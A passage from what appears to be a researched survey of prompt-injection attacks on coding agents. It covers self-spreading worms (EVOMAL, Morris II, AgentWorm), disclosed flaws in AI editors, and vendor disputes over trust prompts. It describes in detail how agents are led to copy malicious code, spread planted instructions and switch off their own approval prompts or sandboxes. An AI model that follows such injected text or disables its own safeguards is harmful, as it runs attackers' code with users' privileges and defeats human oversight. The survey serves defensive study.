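The planted skills contained an inducement, extra material that made a model more likely to copy the malicious code. Without it, the rate at which DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code fell from 41.8% to 11.1% (17 tasks). The paper presents the remaining copying as evidence that the weakness comes from the way these agents learn.

The 11.1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from one model and the measure also picks up harmless copying. In a separate control without the inducement or the malicious code, the measure still registered copying in 13.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tasks. A count of copies therefore can't show how many of the 17 tools were malicious. The main result doesn't have this problem, because the rate with the full attack was 18 to 32 percentage points higher than in the control for all six models, and the test server recorded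 the code running.

Copying also depended on how closely the planted skills matched the work. Most of the skills resembled tools for running tests or inspecting source code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro saved infected tools in 84% of tasks from pytest, a Python testing project, but in only 16% of those from the web framework Django and none from the algebra package SymPy. Across all 500 tasks in the collection, it saved infected tools in 25.8%. Even a single planted skill led to infected tools in 19.6% of the 153 tasks.

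An attacker can improve the match by rewriting the skills' names and descriptions for one family of tasks, without changing what the code does or knowing anything about the victim. This produced the paper's highest rate, 86.7%, for Qwen3-Coder-Next on pytest tasks. But that is only 13 of 15 tasks, and the control without malicious code registered copying in seven. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the count on the same tasks was ten, compared with nine in the control. The combined results for three task families are a better guide, with the six models' rates ranging from 35% to 64% over 85 tasks.

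### After the planted skills are gone

Wu and colleagues next tested whether the infection could continue without the attacker's skills. The agent worked through all 153 tasks, and the researchers then replaced half of the library with tools the agent had just written. After this first round, they removed the eight planted skills and ran five more rounds the same way, so any infection in those rounds had to come from the agent's own copies.

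| Model | Tasks with a new infected tool in the main test | Rate in the last round compared with the initial round |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64 of 153 | 0.02 times |
| Devstral Small 2 | 57 of 153 | 0.92 times |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56 of 153 | 1.97 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 of 153 | 1.19 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31 of 153 | 0.50 times |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 31 of 153 | 0.03 times |

Qwen3-Coder-Next reached 68% (104 tasks) in the last round, slightly higher than in a parallel test in which the planted skills stayed in the library. The infection also continued in Gemma 4 and Devstral, but it shrank in GPT-OSS and almost vanished in the other two models.

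DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied malicious code most often in the main test, yet its infection died out fastest because a copy can spread only if a later task retrieves it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to write task-specific tools, and in the five rounds after the removal, the search never returned one of its infected tools in 765 opportunities. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 wrote more general tools, which the search kept returning for unrelated tasks.

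The paper describes this with a branching process, the kind of model that epidemiologists use to study whether an outbreak grows. The expected number of new infected skills that each existing one produces in the next round is

ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that the model copies an infected skill it has retrieved, q is the number of tasks in a round that retrieve the skill, and φ is the share of newly written skills that enter the next library. If ρ is below 1, the infection eventually dies out. If ρ is above 1, the infection can grow, though it may still die out by chance. A model that is very likely to copy the infected skills it retrieves can therefore have a low ρ if those skills are rarely retrieved.

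The formula explains the mechanism better than it predicts the results. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the researchers estimated c at 0.45, q at 12.3 and φ at 0.995, which gives a ρ of about 5.5, but the infection rate fell by more than half per round on average. They had measured q by adding one infected skill at a time to the original library, where it had little competition. In the real test, many new tools competed for the same five places in the search results. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's own clean tools crowded out its infected ones, but they did not confirm this.

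The result also depends on how much of the skill library is replaced each round. With the planted skills still in place, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate didn't grow when the researchers replaced a quarter of the library, but it rose to about 53% when they replaced half and to 60% when they replaced three quarters. A real library might keep its old entries and add new ones, which would leave more clean skills to compete with the infected ones. The 68% figure therefore shows that an infection can sustain itself, but doesn't predict how far it would spread in a real library.

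Deleting the original skill does not remove the copies, which are hard to find. A blocklist of every planted skill's name caught none of the 275 infected tools that the six models wrote in the main test, because the agents had chosen new names. A standard code scanner caught 85% of the copies, but only 7% after a small change to the malicious code. It also flagged 19% of the agents' clean tools. A classifier for prompt injection caught 11% of the copies and flagged 43% of the clean tools.

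Screening new tools when the agent saves them can be too late to prevent harm. One filter kept every infected tool out of the library, but the agent had usually run the tool before the filter checked it. In 49 of the 153 tasks, the malicious code had already reached the test server.

### The counter-prompt

The researchers' own defence, which they call a counter-prompt, acts earlier, when the agent reads the retrieved skills. It is a short addition to the system prompt that warns the agent about untrusted demands in retrieved code and tells it to write only what the task needs.

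With the counter-prompt, no model's infection rate exceeded 1.8% in the main tests, and the malicious code never reached the server. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. The agents finished about as many tasks as before, but they copied less of the harmless code, which could be a drawback for an agent meant to learn from earlier tools.

Rewording the counter-prompt made little difference, but when the researchers replaced it with a general warning to be careful, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection rate was still about 30%. The counter-prompt works only if the model obeys it, so it offers no guarantee. Wu and colleagues rewrote the planted skills in several ways to get around it, and the rate stayed at or below 1.3%. They did not test an attacker who obtains the counter-prompt's exact text and optimises against it. Because the counter-prompt mainly targets the inducement,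 these results are weaker evidence of how well it would stop plain imitation.

For stronger protection, the paper proposes quarantining everything the agent writes until a trusted reviewer approves it. This would stop unreviewed copies from spreading, provided the agent had no other way to read them. It wouldn't stop the malicious code from running when the agent first copies it, and the agent could no longer learn from its own tools without the reviewer's approval.

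### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested Morris II, a worm named after a 1988 internet worm, on an email assistant that searches a user's past messages for context before drafting a new one. If the search returns a malicious email, the model may copy the email's instructions into the draft, along with private information from other messages. When the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can repeat.

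The researchers wrote their own assistant and gave it 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose messages became public after its collapse. They added the malicious email to each employee's collection and asked the assistant to draft new messages. When the assistant replied to a message or expanded a user's text with 20 past emails as context, about one in five drafts contained both the copied instructions and private information. The rate was lower when it had only a subject line, because the search returned the malicious email less often.

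Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. That holds only if the user sends the draft unchanged and the recipient uses a similar assistant. They call the worm "zero-click", but as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, this means only that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. A user still has to request and send each draft, and could notice the extra text.

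In simulated chains of 20 employees, copying the instructions and stealing data both succeeded more than 90% of the time through the eleventh step, but only 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth. These figures assume that the search always returned the malicious email, so they overstate how far the worm would spread in practice. The tests also used old models, mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the assistant ran no code. The private information went to other users, not to the attacker.

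Even so, the experiment shows a different way from EVOMAL's for an injection to outlast its source. If the first victim deletes the malicious email, copies remain in other people's mailboxes, where the victim can't remove them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a later demonstration, AgentHopper, that extended the idea to coding assistants, using code repositories to store and spread the instructions.

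### Worms among long-running agents

Two studies from 2026 tested worms made of self-copying instructions on agent programs that people use. These worms spread because agents read the instructions and follow them. The AI-driven worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks into machines by ordinary hacking.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to messaging apps. The OpenClaw project reported more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. OpenClaw loads a file of standing instructions at the start of every session and, by default, lets the agent change that file. In the attack, an infected agent persuades another agent in a shared channel to add malicious instructions to its file. The second agent runs them in later sessions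 and passes them on to others. This combines two of the recursive patterns, changed standing instructions and self-replication.

The researchers ran 2,250 trials on unmodified OpenClaw software, using five models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out a test action after a restart, and passed the instructions on when it later received a routine message. The overall success rate was 63%, and rates by model ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight messages. Retrying helped the attacker considerably, as the rates on the first attempt alone ranged from 22% to 62%.

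The success rate also depended on how the infected agent spread the attack. The attack succeeded in 82% of trials when the agent recommended a malicious skill, 55% when it sent the instructions directly, and 51% when it shared a web page. Kimi-K2.5 was the only model that resisted the skill in a large share of trials.

In a separate set of 90 trials, the saved instructions were still in the file after five restarts every time. The agents carried them out again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. The worm also spread through chains of up to five agents. The chains averaged 4.8 steps through skills and 4.1 through web pages, but only 3.0 when each agent had to write out the instructions for the next. The models gradually weakened the wording as they rewrote it, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo garbled copies in the Prompt Infection experiments.

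When the researchers restricted which commands the agents could run, none of the test actions succeeded, but the worm still spread. Agents saved the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%, without obvious harm. A sandbox that discarded all file changes at the end of each session stopped the attack completely, because the instructions never reached the real file. The usual sandbox for a coding agent might not stop it, since it lets the agent change the project folder, where rule files are often kept.

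The researchers found 50 user backups and active set-ups on GitHub, and none had OpenClaw's sandbox switched on. This suggests that the vulnerable set-up was common, although people who publish their configuration files may not be typical users.

The second study, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026), covers three open-source agent programs, which it doesn't name because their developers were still working on fixes. These programs run the agent on a schedule to check for unfinished work. If the agent's stored notes contain malicious instructions, the next check loads them and can lead the agent to send them to others, even when no one is using it.

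The worm travelled through three agents on each program, and through another chain of three that crossed between programs. Nobody had to do anything after the first message. The same instructions worked on different programs. Zhang and colleagues, however, had to adapt AgentWorm for a second program, Hermes Agent, whose security scanner blocked the original version every time. The adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials.

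Zha and Wang found 31 places where the three programs store text that later returns to the model. In 26 of them, the text returns as part of the user's prompt, and the models followed it more often there than in the system prompt, though the paper describes the rates only as "high" and "lower". They also report 100% success with both models tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't give the number of trials, so that figure could come from very few runs. The results show that the attack is possible on these programs, but not how reliable it is. Zha and Wang also propose a defence that tracks untrusted text after an agent stores it.

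### What is copied, and who has to act

| Attack | What is copied | What people still have to do | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | Instructions in emails | Request drafts and send them | An email assistant they wrote, with real emails |
| AgentWorm | Instructions in a settings file, or a link or skill that leads to them | Keep using the agent as normal | Unmodified OpenClaw, with a simulated messaging channel |
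| Zha and Wang's worm | Instructions in stored notes, sometimes reworded | Nothing after the first message | Three existing agent programs, in private test accounts |
| EVOMAL | Executable code | Give the agent new tasks | Mainly a research agent, with a library they assembled |

Copied instructions do harm only if each new model follows them, so a more cautious model can stop the infection. Copied code does the same thing every time it runs, and the model running it may never identify it as an attack. However, code spreads in EVOMAL only when an agent writes a new tool that resembles an old one.

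Of these experiments, AgentWorm's used the most realistic software, but its surroundings were less realistic. Real channels are full of other messages, and a person might notice one agent asking another to change its settings, so Zhang and colleagues expect real infections to spread more slowly. Their projection that a worm could infect about 95% of 40,000 agents assumes that each agent is in regular contact with five others, all running the same vulnerable set-up.

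EVOMAL is the most relevant to coding, but it depends on a library of self-written tools that many coding agents don't keep. The researchers also ran the attack on OpenHands and Claude Code, both with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found similar rates. In those tests, they supplied the same search results as before and asked the agent to write a tool. These tests show that the two programs don't prevent the copying, but not that their ordinary users have a library through which it could spread.

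Where the copies are stored also determines who can remove them. An OpenClaw user can inspect one settings file, although another infected agent may prompt the user's agent to change it again. The owner of a skill library has to check every tool the agent wrote after the first infection, including those with harmless names.

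## Flaws reported in released products

Security researchers who find a flaw in a released product usually tell its maker, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Many flaws receive a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and some also receive a severity score from 0 to 10. A vulnerability report normally proves that an attack was possible on a certain version of a product with certain settings. It rarely covers enough attempts to show how often the attack works, and it doesn't show that anyone has used the attack on a real victim. The severity score reflects how easy and how damaging an attack would be, not how likely it is.

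### Applications that ran the model's code

Early reports concerned applications that turned a user's question into code and ran it on the application's server. Developers often build such applications with a framework, a library of ready-made parts. One function in the framework LangChain, for example, answered questions about a spreadsheet by putting the user's question into a prompt, asking the model for Python code, and running that code. Anyone who could type a question could therefore try to run their own code on the server.

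Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024), audited 11 frameworks for remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities. Their tool, LLMSmith, searches a framework's source code for chains of calls from a function meant for application developers to one that executes code. It found 51 such chains in about 20 seconds, with a false positive rate of 13.7%. The audit uncovered 20 vulnerabilities, 19 allowing remote code execution and one letting an attacker read or write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. Thirteen received CVE identifiers, six with a severity score of 9.8.

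The researchers then collected 51 applications that the flaws might affect. They found some by searching public source code for the vulnerable functions, and others by searching app markets for similar descriptions. Their attacks succeeded against 17, with remote code execution in 16 and SQL injection in one. The researchers had looked for likely targets, so these results don't show what share of all AI applications were vulnerable. Some of the other 34 may also have been vulnerable, since an attack could fail because the model happened to answer differently that time. On local copies of vulnerable applications, the researchers showed that an attacker could change the answers other users received, leak those users' data, and potentially take over the whole server.

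The SQL injection case is an example of what Pedro, Castro and colleagues had called prompt-to-SQL injection, or P2SQL, in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023). If a shop's assistant turns customers' questions into database queries, a malicious customer can ask for a query that deletes records or returns other people's orders, and the model may write it even if the developer's prompt forbids this. An attacker can also put the request in a text field of the database, such as a product review, where the assistant may read it while answering someone else. Pedro and colleagues tested seven models and found the weakness widespread.

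Parameterised queries, the standard protection against SQL injection, don't solve this problem, because the model writes the command as well as the values inserted into it. Liu, Deng and colleagues mention two defences that researchers proposed instead. One limits what the assistant's database account can do, and the other rewrites each query before it runs, for example so that it returns only the current customer's records. Both work outside the model, so a successful injection doesn't disable them.

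Vanna, an open-source library for querying databases in ordinary language, could chart a query's result by asking a language model for a short Python program and running it. In June 2024, the security company JFrog reported that a user's question could control what that program did (CVE-2024-5565). Restricting the database account's permissions would not have prevented this, because the program ran with the rights of the whole application.

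The fixes left application developers responsible for much of the security. Vanna's maintainers warned that the chart feature could run arbitrary code and advised developers to put it in a sandbox. LangChain moved its riskier tools into a separate experimental package, and its spreadsheet function now works only if the developer sets an option acknowledging the danger. These changes make the risk harder to overlook but still let developers accept it. Liu, Deng and colleagues doubted that conventional sandboxes would suit such applications, because sandboxes are bulky and strict limits could break some features. ChatGPT's data-analysis feature runs code in a container, which shows that at least a large provider can make isolation work.

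### Code editors with agents inside

Researchers look for ways past the limits a coding agent is meant to enforce, such as an approval prompt or a sandbox. Executing the model's output is not in itself a flaw, because the agent is designed to run commands.

In December 2025, The Hacker News reported that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors over six months. Marzouk called them IDEsaster, after integrated development environments (IDEs). The flaws affected Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, among other products. Of the flaws, 24 received CVE identifiers.

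The attacks combined a prompt injection, a tool call that needed no approval, and an ordinary feature of the editor. Editors have long been able to fetch files from the web or start other programs according to a project's settings. This was less risky when only people changed the settings, but an agent that can edit project files can often edit the settings too. In one group of attacks, the agent read a secret and then wrote a file that made the editor send a request containing the secret to the attacker's server. In two others, the agent changed settings so that the editor ran a malicious program.

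In these attacks, the agent edits a file, and the editor's response to that edit completes the attack without the agent having to run a suspicious command. A control that examines only the agent's shell commands would therefore miss the harmful edit. The code-execution attacks depended on automatic approval of file edits, which the products allowed by default for files inside the project.

Marzouk told The Hacker News that several of the attack chains worked on every AI editor tested, and argued that the companies had treated old editor features as safe without considering what an agent could do with them. CVE counts are a poor measure of which products were worse, because the same kind of data leak received a CVE identifier in Cursor, Roo Code and Junie but not in Copilot or Kiro, while Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code with a security warning.

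### An agent that switches off its own approval prompts

One of the best-known flaws is CVE-2025-53773 in GitHub Copilot. The independent researcher Johann Rehberger published it on August 12, 2025, in a series that described a flaw in an AI product every day that month. Willison (2025) explains in *The Summer of Johann* that an injection could get Copilot to edit a VS Code settings file and turn on automatic approval for its own tool calls.

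Suppose the maintainer from the earlier example asks Copilot to fix the login bug, and the bug report contains planted text. At the start of the session, Copilot needs the maintainer's approval to run commands but not to edit files. The planted text leads it to edit the file that contains the approval setting, turning off the approval requirement. The text can then lead Copilot to run any command without the maintainer's approval.

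The attack is recursive in the sense that the agent's first action removes a limit on its later ones, but it falls just outside the broad definition of recursive injection because no model writes a new instruction. The practical effect is similar, because deleting the bug report doesn't turn the approval prompts back on. Any actions triggered by a later injection from a different source wouldn't need approval either.

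Microsoft released a fix in its August 2025 security updates. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, June 2026) reports that VS Code now stops the model from changing a project's editor settings without explicit approval. The fix breaks the attack chain by treating files that control the editor differently from ordinary project files, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising an injection.

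Other products had the same weakness. Rehberger found that the coding agent Amp could also change its own configuration and give itself new commands and MCP servers. Amp's developers fixed the flaw. Kalendarov and colleagues at the security company Cymulate found that Amazon's editor Kiro let its agent write a task that would run the next time someone opened the project. This flaw received a severity score of 8.8, and Amazon fixed it in Kiro 0.11 by requiring approval for edits to files containing such tasks.

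The problem persisted into late 2026. *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) describes flaws in the browsers built into five tools, including Cursor, Copilot and Codex. These flaws let malicious pages steal credentials, read local files and persuade agents to disable their own safeguards. None of these reports shows how often an agent would comply with such a request, but in the IssueTrojanBench experiment agents usually complied when the request was in a bug report.

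### Two demonstrations from 2026

In June 2026, Tenet Security demonstrated an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses Sentry normally contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers report errors. An attacker can use the same key to submit a false report containing instructions. Muncaster (2026) explains in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the attack takes effect when a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent retrieves the false report over MCP. The instructions look like Sentry's own advice, so the agent runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

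This is indirect prompt injection through a tool's output, although Tenet calls it a new class of attack. The CARI experiments used error messages in much the same way. Tenet's contribution is a route through a widely used product that requires no access to the target's systems. The key is meant to be public, so the company under attack has not made a mistake by exposing it.

Tenet reports that it confirmed the attack against more than 100 real-world targets, with a success rate of 85% across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when they were instructed to ignore untrusted data. Muncaster doesn't report how many attempts Tenet made with each agent or which approval settings it used, so the rate is hard to compare with those from controlled experiments. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a false report, but only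 those whose developers connect a coding agent to Sentry would be at risk from this attack. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem appearing large.

In July 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes how a "clean" code repository could expose an agent to prompt injection and give an attacker remote control of the developer's machine, putting stored credentials at risk. Scanning such a repository's files before opening it may give false reassurance. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but does not measure how many repositories would work this way or how often Claude Code would follow the injected instructions.

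### When the model is not involved

Tenet's attack works only if the model acts on the false report. In other flaws, the program around the model runs untrusted code without any action by the model, and may do so before the model has started. Making models better at resisting injection would not fix these flaws.

In September 2026, Manifold Security published a group of flaws in coding agents under the name GitSpawn. Most software projects use Git to track changes, and a project's local Git configuration can name a command for Git to run when it checks which files have changed. Coding agents call Git in the background to learn about the project, so opening a malicious project could be enough to run the attacker's command. The command ran with the user's rights, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

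The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in seven agents that let a malicious .git config trigger a command. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user had agreed to trust the project. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user had logged in. In another agent, goose, the command executes "before goose ever contacts the model", according to its developers.

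Downloading a project through Git does not copy the other person's local configuration, so the attack works only if the victim receives the project another way, such as in a shared archive or on a USB stick. This makes it less convenient than planting text in a public bug report, though job applicants and contractors do receive projects as archives.

By September 1, 2026, developers had fixed the flaws in goose, Cursor and Codex, and one of the two in Claude Code. The other Claude Code flaw remained, and Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable. Fixes may not last. The security company Sonar reported that a November 2025 version of Claude Code no longer ran Git before the user trusted the project, but Manifold found the same behaviour again in a June 2026 version. The weakness is older than coding agents, since VS Code and the JetBrains editors had similar flaws years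 ago.

Kalendarov and colleagues found a related flaw on Windows. When Copilot's command-line version, Gemini CLI and the Codex desktop app needed Git, they searched the project folder before the system's own folders, and would run a malicious program there if it had the right name. Copilot did this before the user saw a prompt about trusting the project.

On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR published Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how agents install plugins. Attackers sometimes take over a popular plugin and replace its code, so marketplaces "pin" each plugin to one reviewed version, using a hash of the contents that identifies that exact version. AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still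 report that it had installed the reviewed version.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the fix takes one line of code, which compares the version on disk with the pinned version and stops if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their products by September 21. Microsoft had not, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything when it happens. The victim must, however, already have a plugin whose repository the attacker controls. *Plugin4Shell* also reports that millions of agents were affected, but this figure counts every agent with the flaw, whether or not anyone attacked it. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that, it says, were unaffected. The flaw was still serious, because even companies that had carefully reviewed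 every plugin were exposed.

The two kinds of flaw need different fixes. An agent can check a plugin's version correctly every time, but no model can yet reliably identify which sentences in a bug report it should follow. The Copilot flaw shares features of both kinds, because it began with a misled model but was fixed by a rule in the surrounding program.

Some attacks combine the two. In Cursor's command-line version, Kalendarov and colleagues got the model to write a malicious program into the project folder. Cursor displayed the file to the user as a block of text and showed no approval prompt. After a restart, it ran the new file as if it were one of its own tools. The injection supplied the malicious program, so it did not have to come with the project.

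### Did the user accept the risk?

Companies disagree about which of these findings are flaws. Most coding agents ask users whether they trust a project before starting work in it. If a user says yes and the project turns out to be malicious and runs code, some companies regard that as the result of the user's decision.

Anthropic has argued in the most detail that behaviour a user has approved through a trust prompt is not a flaw. *TrustFall*, a report by the security company Adversa AI, found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line versions of Cursor and Copilot all start the MCP servers that a project defines as soon as the user accepts the trust prompt. These servers are programs that run on the user's own computer, outside the agent's sandbox. According to *TrustFall*, Anthropic replied that accepting the prompt means consenting to the project's whole configuration, so the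 behaviour was working as intended.

This argument has considerable merit. Programmers run other people's code all the time, and a malicious project could also attack through its tests or its installation script. No useful agent could protect its user from everything in a project the user has chosen to run. Willison offers a similar explanation for the many flaws in Rehberger's series that companies left unfixed after 90 or 120 days. He suspects that in most of those cases a fix would have made the product much less useful.

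Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can treat the trust prompt as the security boundary, but objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Claude Code's prompt used to warn that a project's MCP servers could run code, and it let users trust the project while keeping those servers turned off. Version 2.1 replaced it with a general question about whether the user trusts the project. The new prompt mentions that Claude Code can execute files in the folder, but not that a separate program may start and have access to the rest of the computer. Gemini CLI, by contrast, lists the servers by name. All four products make "yes" the default answer.

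Even a careful user would find it hard to judge whether a project is safe to trust. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) points out that a project can cause code to run through its settings, skills, editor tasks or ordinary programs, and that a reviewer has to check all of them because an attacker needs only one. OpenAI had added a second review to Codex for hooks, which are commands that run at set points in a session. Datadog got around this review by defining an MCP server instead, which Codex started as soon as the user trusted the project. Datadog advises users to treat trusting a project as equivalent to running its code, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without valuable credentials.

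The argument about consent is weaker when an approval prompt is misleading. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes an attack that uses symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. A malicious project contains a link that looks like its own settings file but leads to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. The project also includes instructions for the agent to edit the supposed settings file. In several products, the user saw a request to edit the harmless-looking file, but the agent changed the sensitive one. In Claude Code, the model recognised the real target in its reasoning, but the prompt didn't show it to the user.

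Three of the six products Wiz tested had a worse flaw than showing a misleading name, because they changed the file without the user's approval. Windsurf made the change before its "accept" button appeared, Amazon Q made it and then offered to undo it, and Augment did not ask for permission.

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report as outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent means little if the approval prompt leaves out information the user needs. Wiz has the better argument on this narrower point, because a user who trusts a project may expect the agent to change files in it but has no reason to expect that approving an edit to one file will change another.

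Anthropic's product now resolves such links and warns the user. The company told Wiz it introduced the warning in version 2.1.32 on February 5, 2026, nine days before it received the report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested, though this is unclear from the two accounts.

OpenAI closed the report from Kalendarov and colleagues about the Codex desktop app for a different reason. It argued that an attacker who could replace the Git program on someone's computer would already have access to that computer. The researchers answered that their attack adds a file to a project folder rather than replacing anything. An attacker can do this by sharing a project, without access to the victim's machine. Cursor similarly closed the report it received because the attack required a malicious program, even though the researchers had shown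 that an injection could make Cursor create one.

The table gives the status of each flaw when the researchers or reporters last described it. Some of the products may have changed since.

| Flaw | Fixed | Not fixed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers that start once the user trusts a project | None reported | Claude Code (Anthropic declined) | April 2026 |
| Malicious programs in the project folder on Windows | None reported | Cursor and Codex (reports closed), Copilot (no date for a fix), Gemini CLI (accepted as valid, no patch) | June 2026 |
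| Unapproved edits to Kiro's task file | Kiro | | June 2026 |
| Misleading links (GhostApproval) | Amazon Q, Cursor, Google Antigravity; Claude Code now shows a warning | Augment, Windsurf | July 2026 |
| Git configuration (GitSpawn) | goose, Cursor, Codex, one route in Claude Code | Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build, a second route in Claude Code | September 1, 2026 |
| Plugin versions (Plugin4Shell) | Claude Code, Codex | Copilot, Gemini CLI (Google declined) | September 21, 2026 |

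Anthropic declined the TrustFall report but had earlier fixed a flaw that started MCP servers before the trust prompt appeared, and another that let a project skip the prompt. The fixes are consistent with Anthropic's stated position, since a user can't have accepted a risk before being asked. But Adversa AI counts three fixes in six months for dangerous settings that Claude Code accepted from project files, and argues that Anthropic should have reviewed all such settings together instead of waiting for someone to report each one.

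Better prompts would make consent more meaningful, but they might not prevent many attacks. Few of the hired testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the clearly dangerous command, even though the prompt showed it in full. The result also weakens the companies' case, because it suggests that a user's approval is poor evidence that they understood the risk.

Trusting a project also doesn't mean trusting text that arrives later. The maintainer in the login example wrote most of the project and has good reason to trust it, but the bug report comes from a stranger. Kalendarov and colleagues make this point about Kiro, where the user decided once whether to trust a folder, but an injection could arrive at any time afterwards. The argument that the user accepted the risk is therefore much weaker for injections into legitimate projects than for malicious projects.

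Many teams run coding agents on automated build servers to examine proposed changes. Adversa AI found that Claude Code skips the trust prompt there because there is no terminal in which to show it. In Adversa AI's test on its own project, a proposed change that defined a malicious MCP server was enough to send the build server's stored secrets, including a fake key planted for the test, to an outside address.

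## Attacks observed in real use

News reports often describe very different events as attacks on AI agents. In prompt injection, the agent reads text that tricks it into working for an attacker. In other incidents, ordinary malware already running on the computer uses the agent as a tool. An attacker may also get someone to install a malicious add-on, such as an editor extension or a skill, which can do harm through its own code without deceiving a model.

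The difference affects which defences would have helped. A model that never followed planted instructions would stop an injection, but it would do much less against malware running under the user's account, because that malware can read the user's files with or without an agent.

### A rule file in a Downloads folder

The clearest case of injection became public on October 22, 2026. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an alert from an unnamed customer's computer, where the company's monitoring had stopped a coding agent from installing an npm package from a known malware campaign. Researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the instruction to install the package to a rule file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working, and found that the file looked like ordinary engineering notes.

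Forever blocked the installation before any code ran, so the attack did no confirmed damage. It might have done little even if the installation had finished. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026), the campaign delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a macOS program to start the installation.

Forever has the file and saw the agent acting on it, so the evidence for injection is strong if its account is accurate. How the file got there is unknown. Forever built a web page to show that a site can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Marc David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and received a harmless file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without asking by default, though they show a notification, while Brave asked for approval. The test confirms that this route works, but not that an attacker used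 it against this customer.

Forever also ran the original file in an isolated virtual machine. The file led Codex to change its own settings so that the attacker's command would run again in later sessions, whatever folder the user opened. It also directed Codex to start a second session without approval prompts or a sandbox, which comes close to the relay form of recursive injection because one agent session sets another to work. Forever reports success in more than 90% of its Codex tests, but most used a harmless substitute for the package, and it ran the real package only once.

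Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. This figure seems to count every company where at least one employee does this, so it doesn't mean that half of all developers do. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Forever's article is partly an advertisement, because the company sells monitoring for AI agents, and that nobody has independently checked Forever's figures.

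### Cline's issue handler

The February 2026 incident involving Cline, an open-source coding agent, reached users, but the evidence that it began with an injection is less direct. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added an automated handler, built on Claude, that read every new issue on the project's GitHub page and could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

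The handler could not change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly release process, which held the credentials for publishing Cline. An attacker who misled the handler could put altered files in the cache. When the release process loaded them, the attacker's code would run and could copy the credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026. After several more attempts to reach the company, he published it on February 9 in *Clinejection* (2026). Cline removed the handler within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its credentials.

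On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, the agent that Zhang and colleagues later used in their AgentWorm experiments. The altered version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations (The Hacker News, 2026).

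Cline compared the altered package with the previous one and found the program itself unchanged. It says that the attacker took no user data and that its editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected. The confirmed damage was therefore mostly unwanted software and the work of removing it, but the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to the same people.

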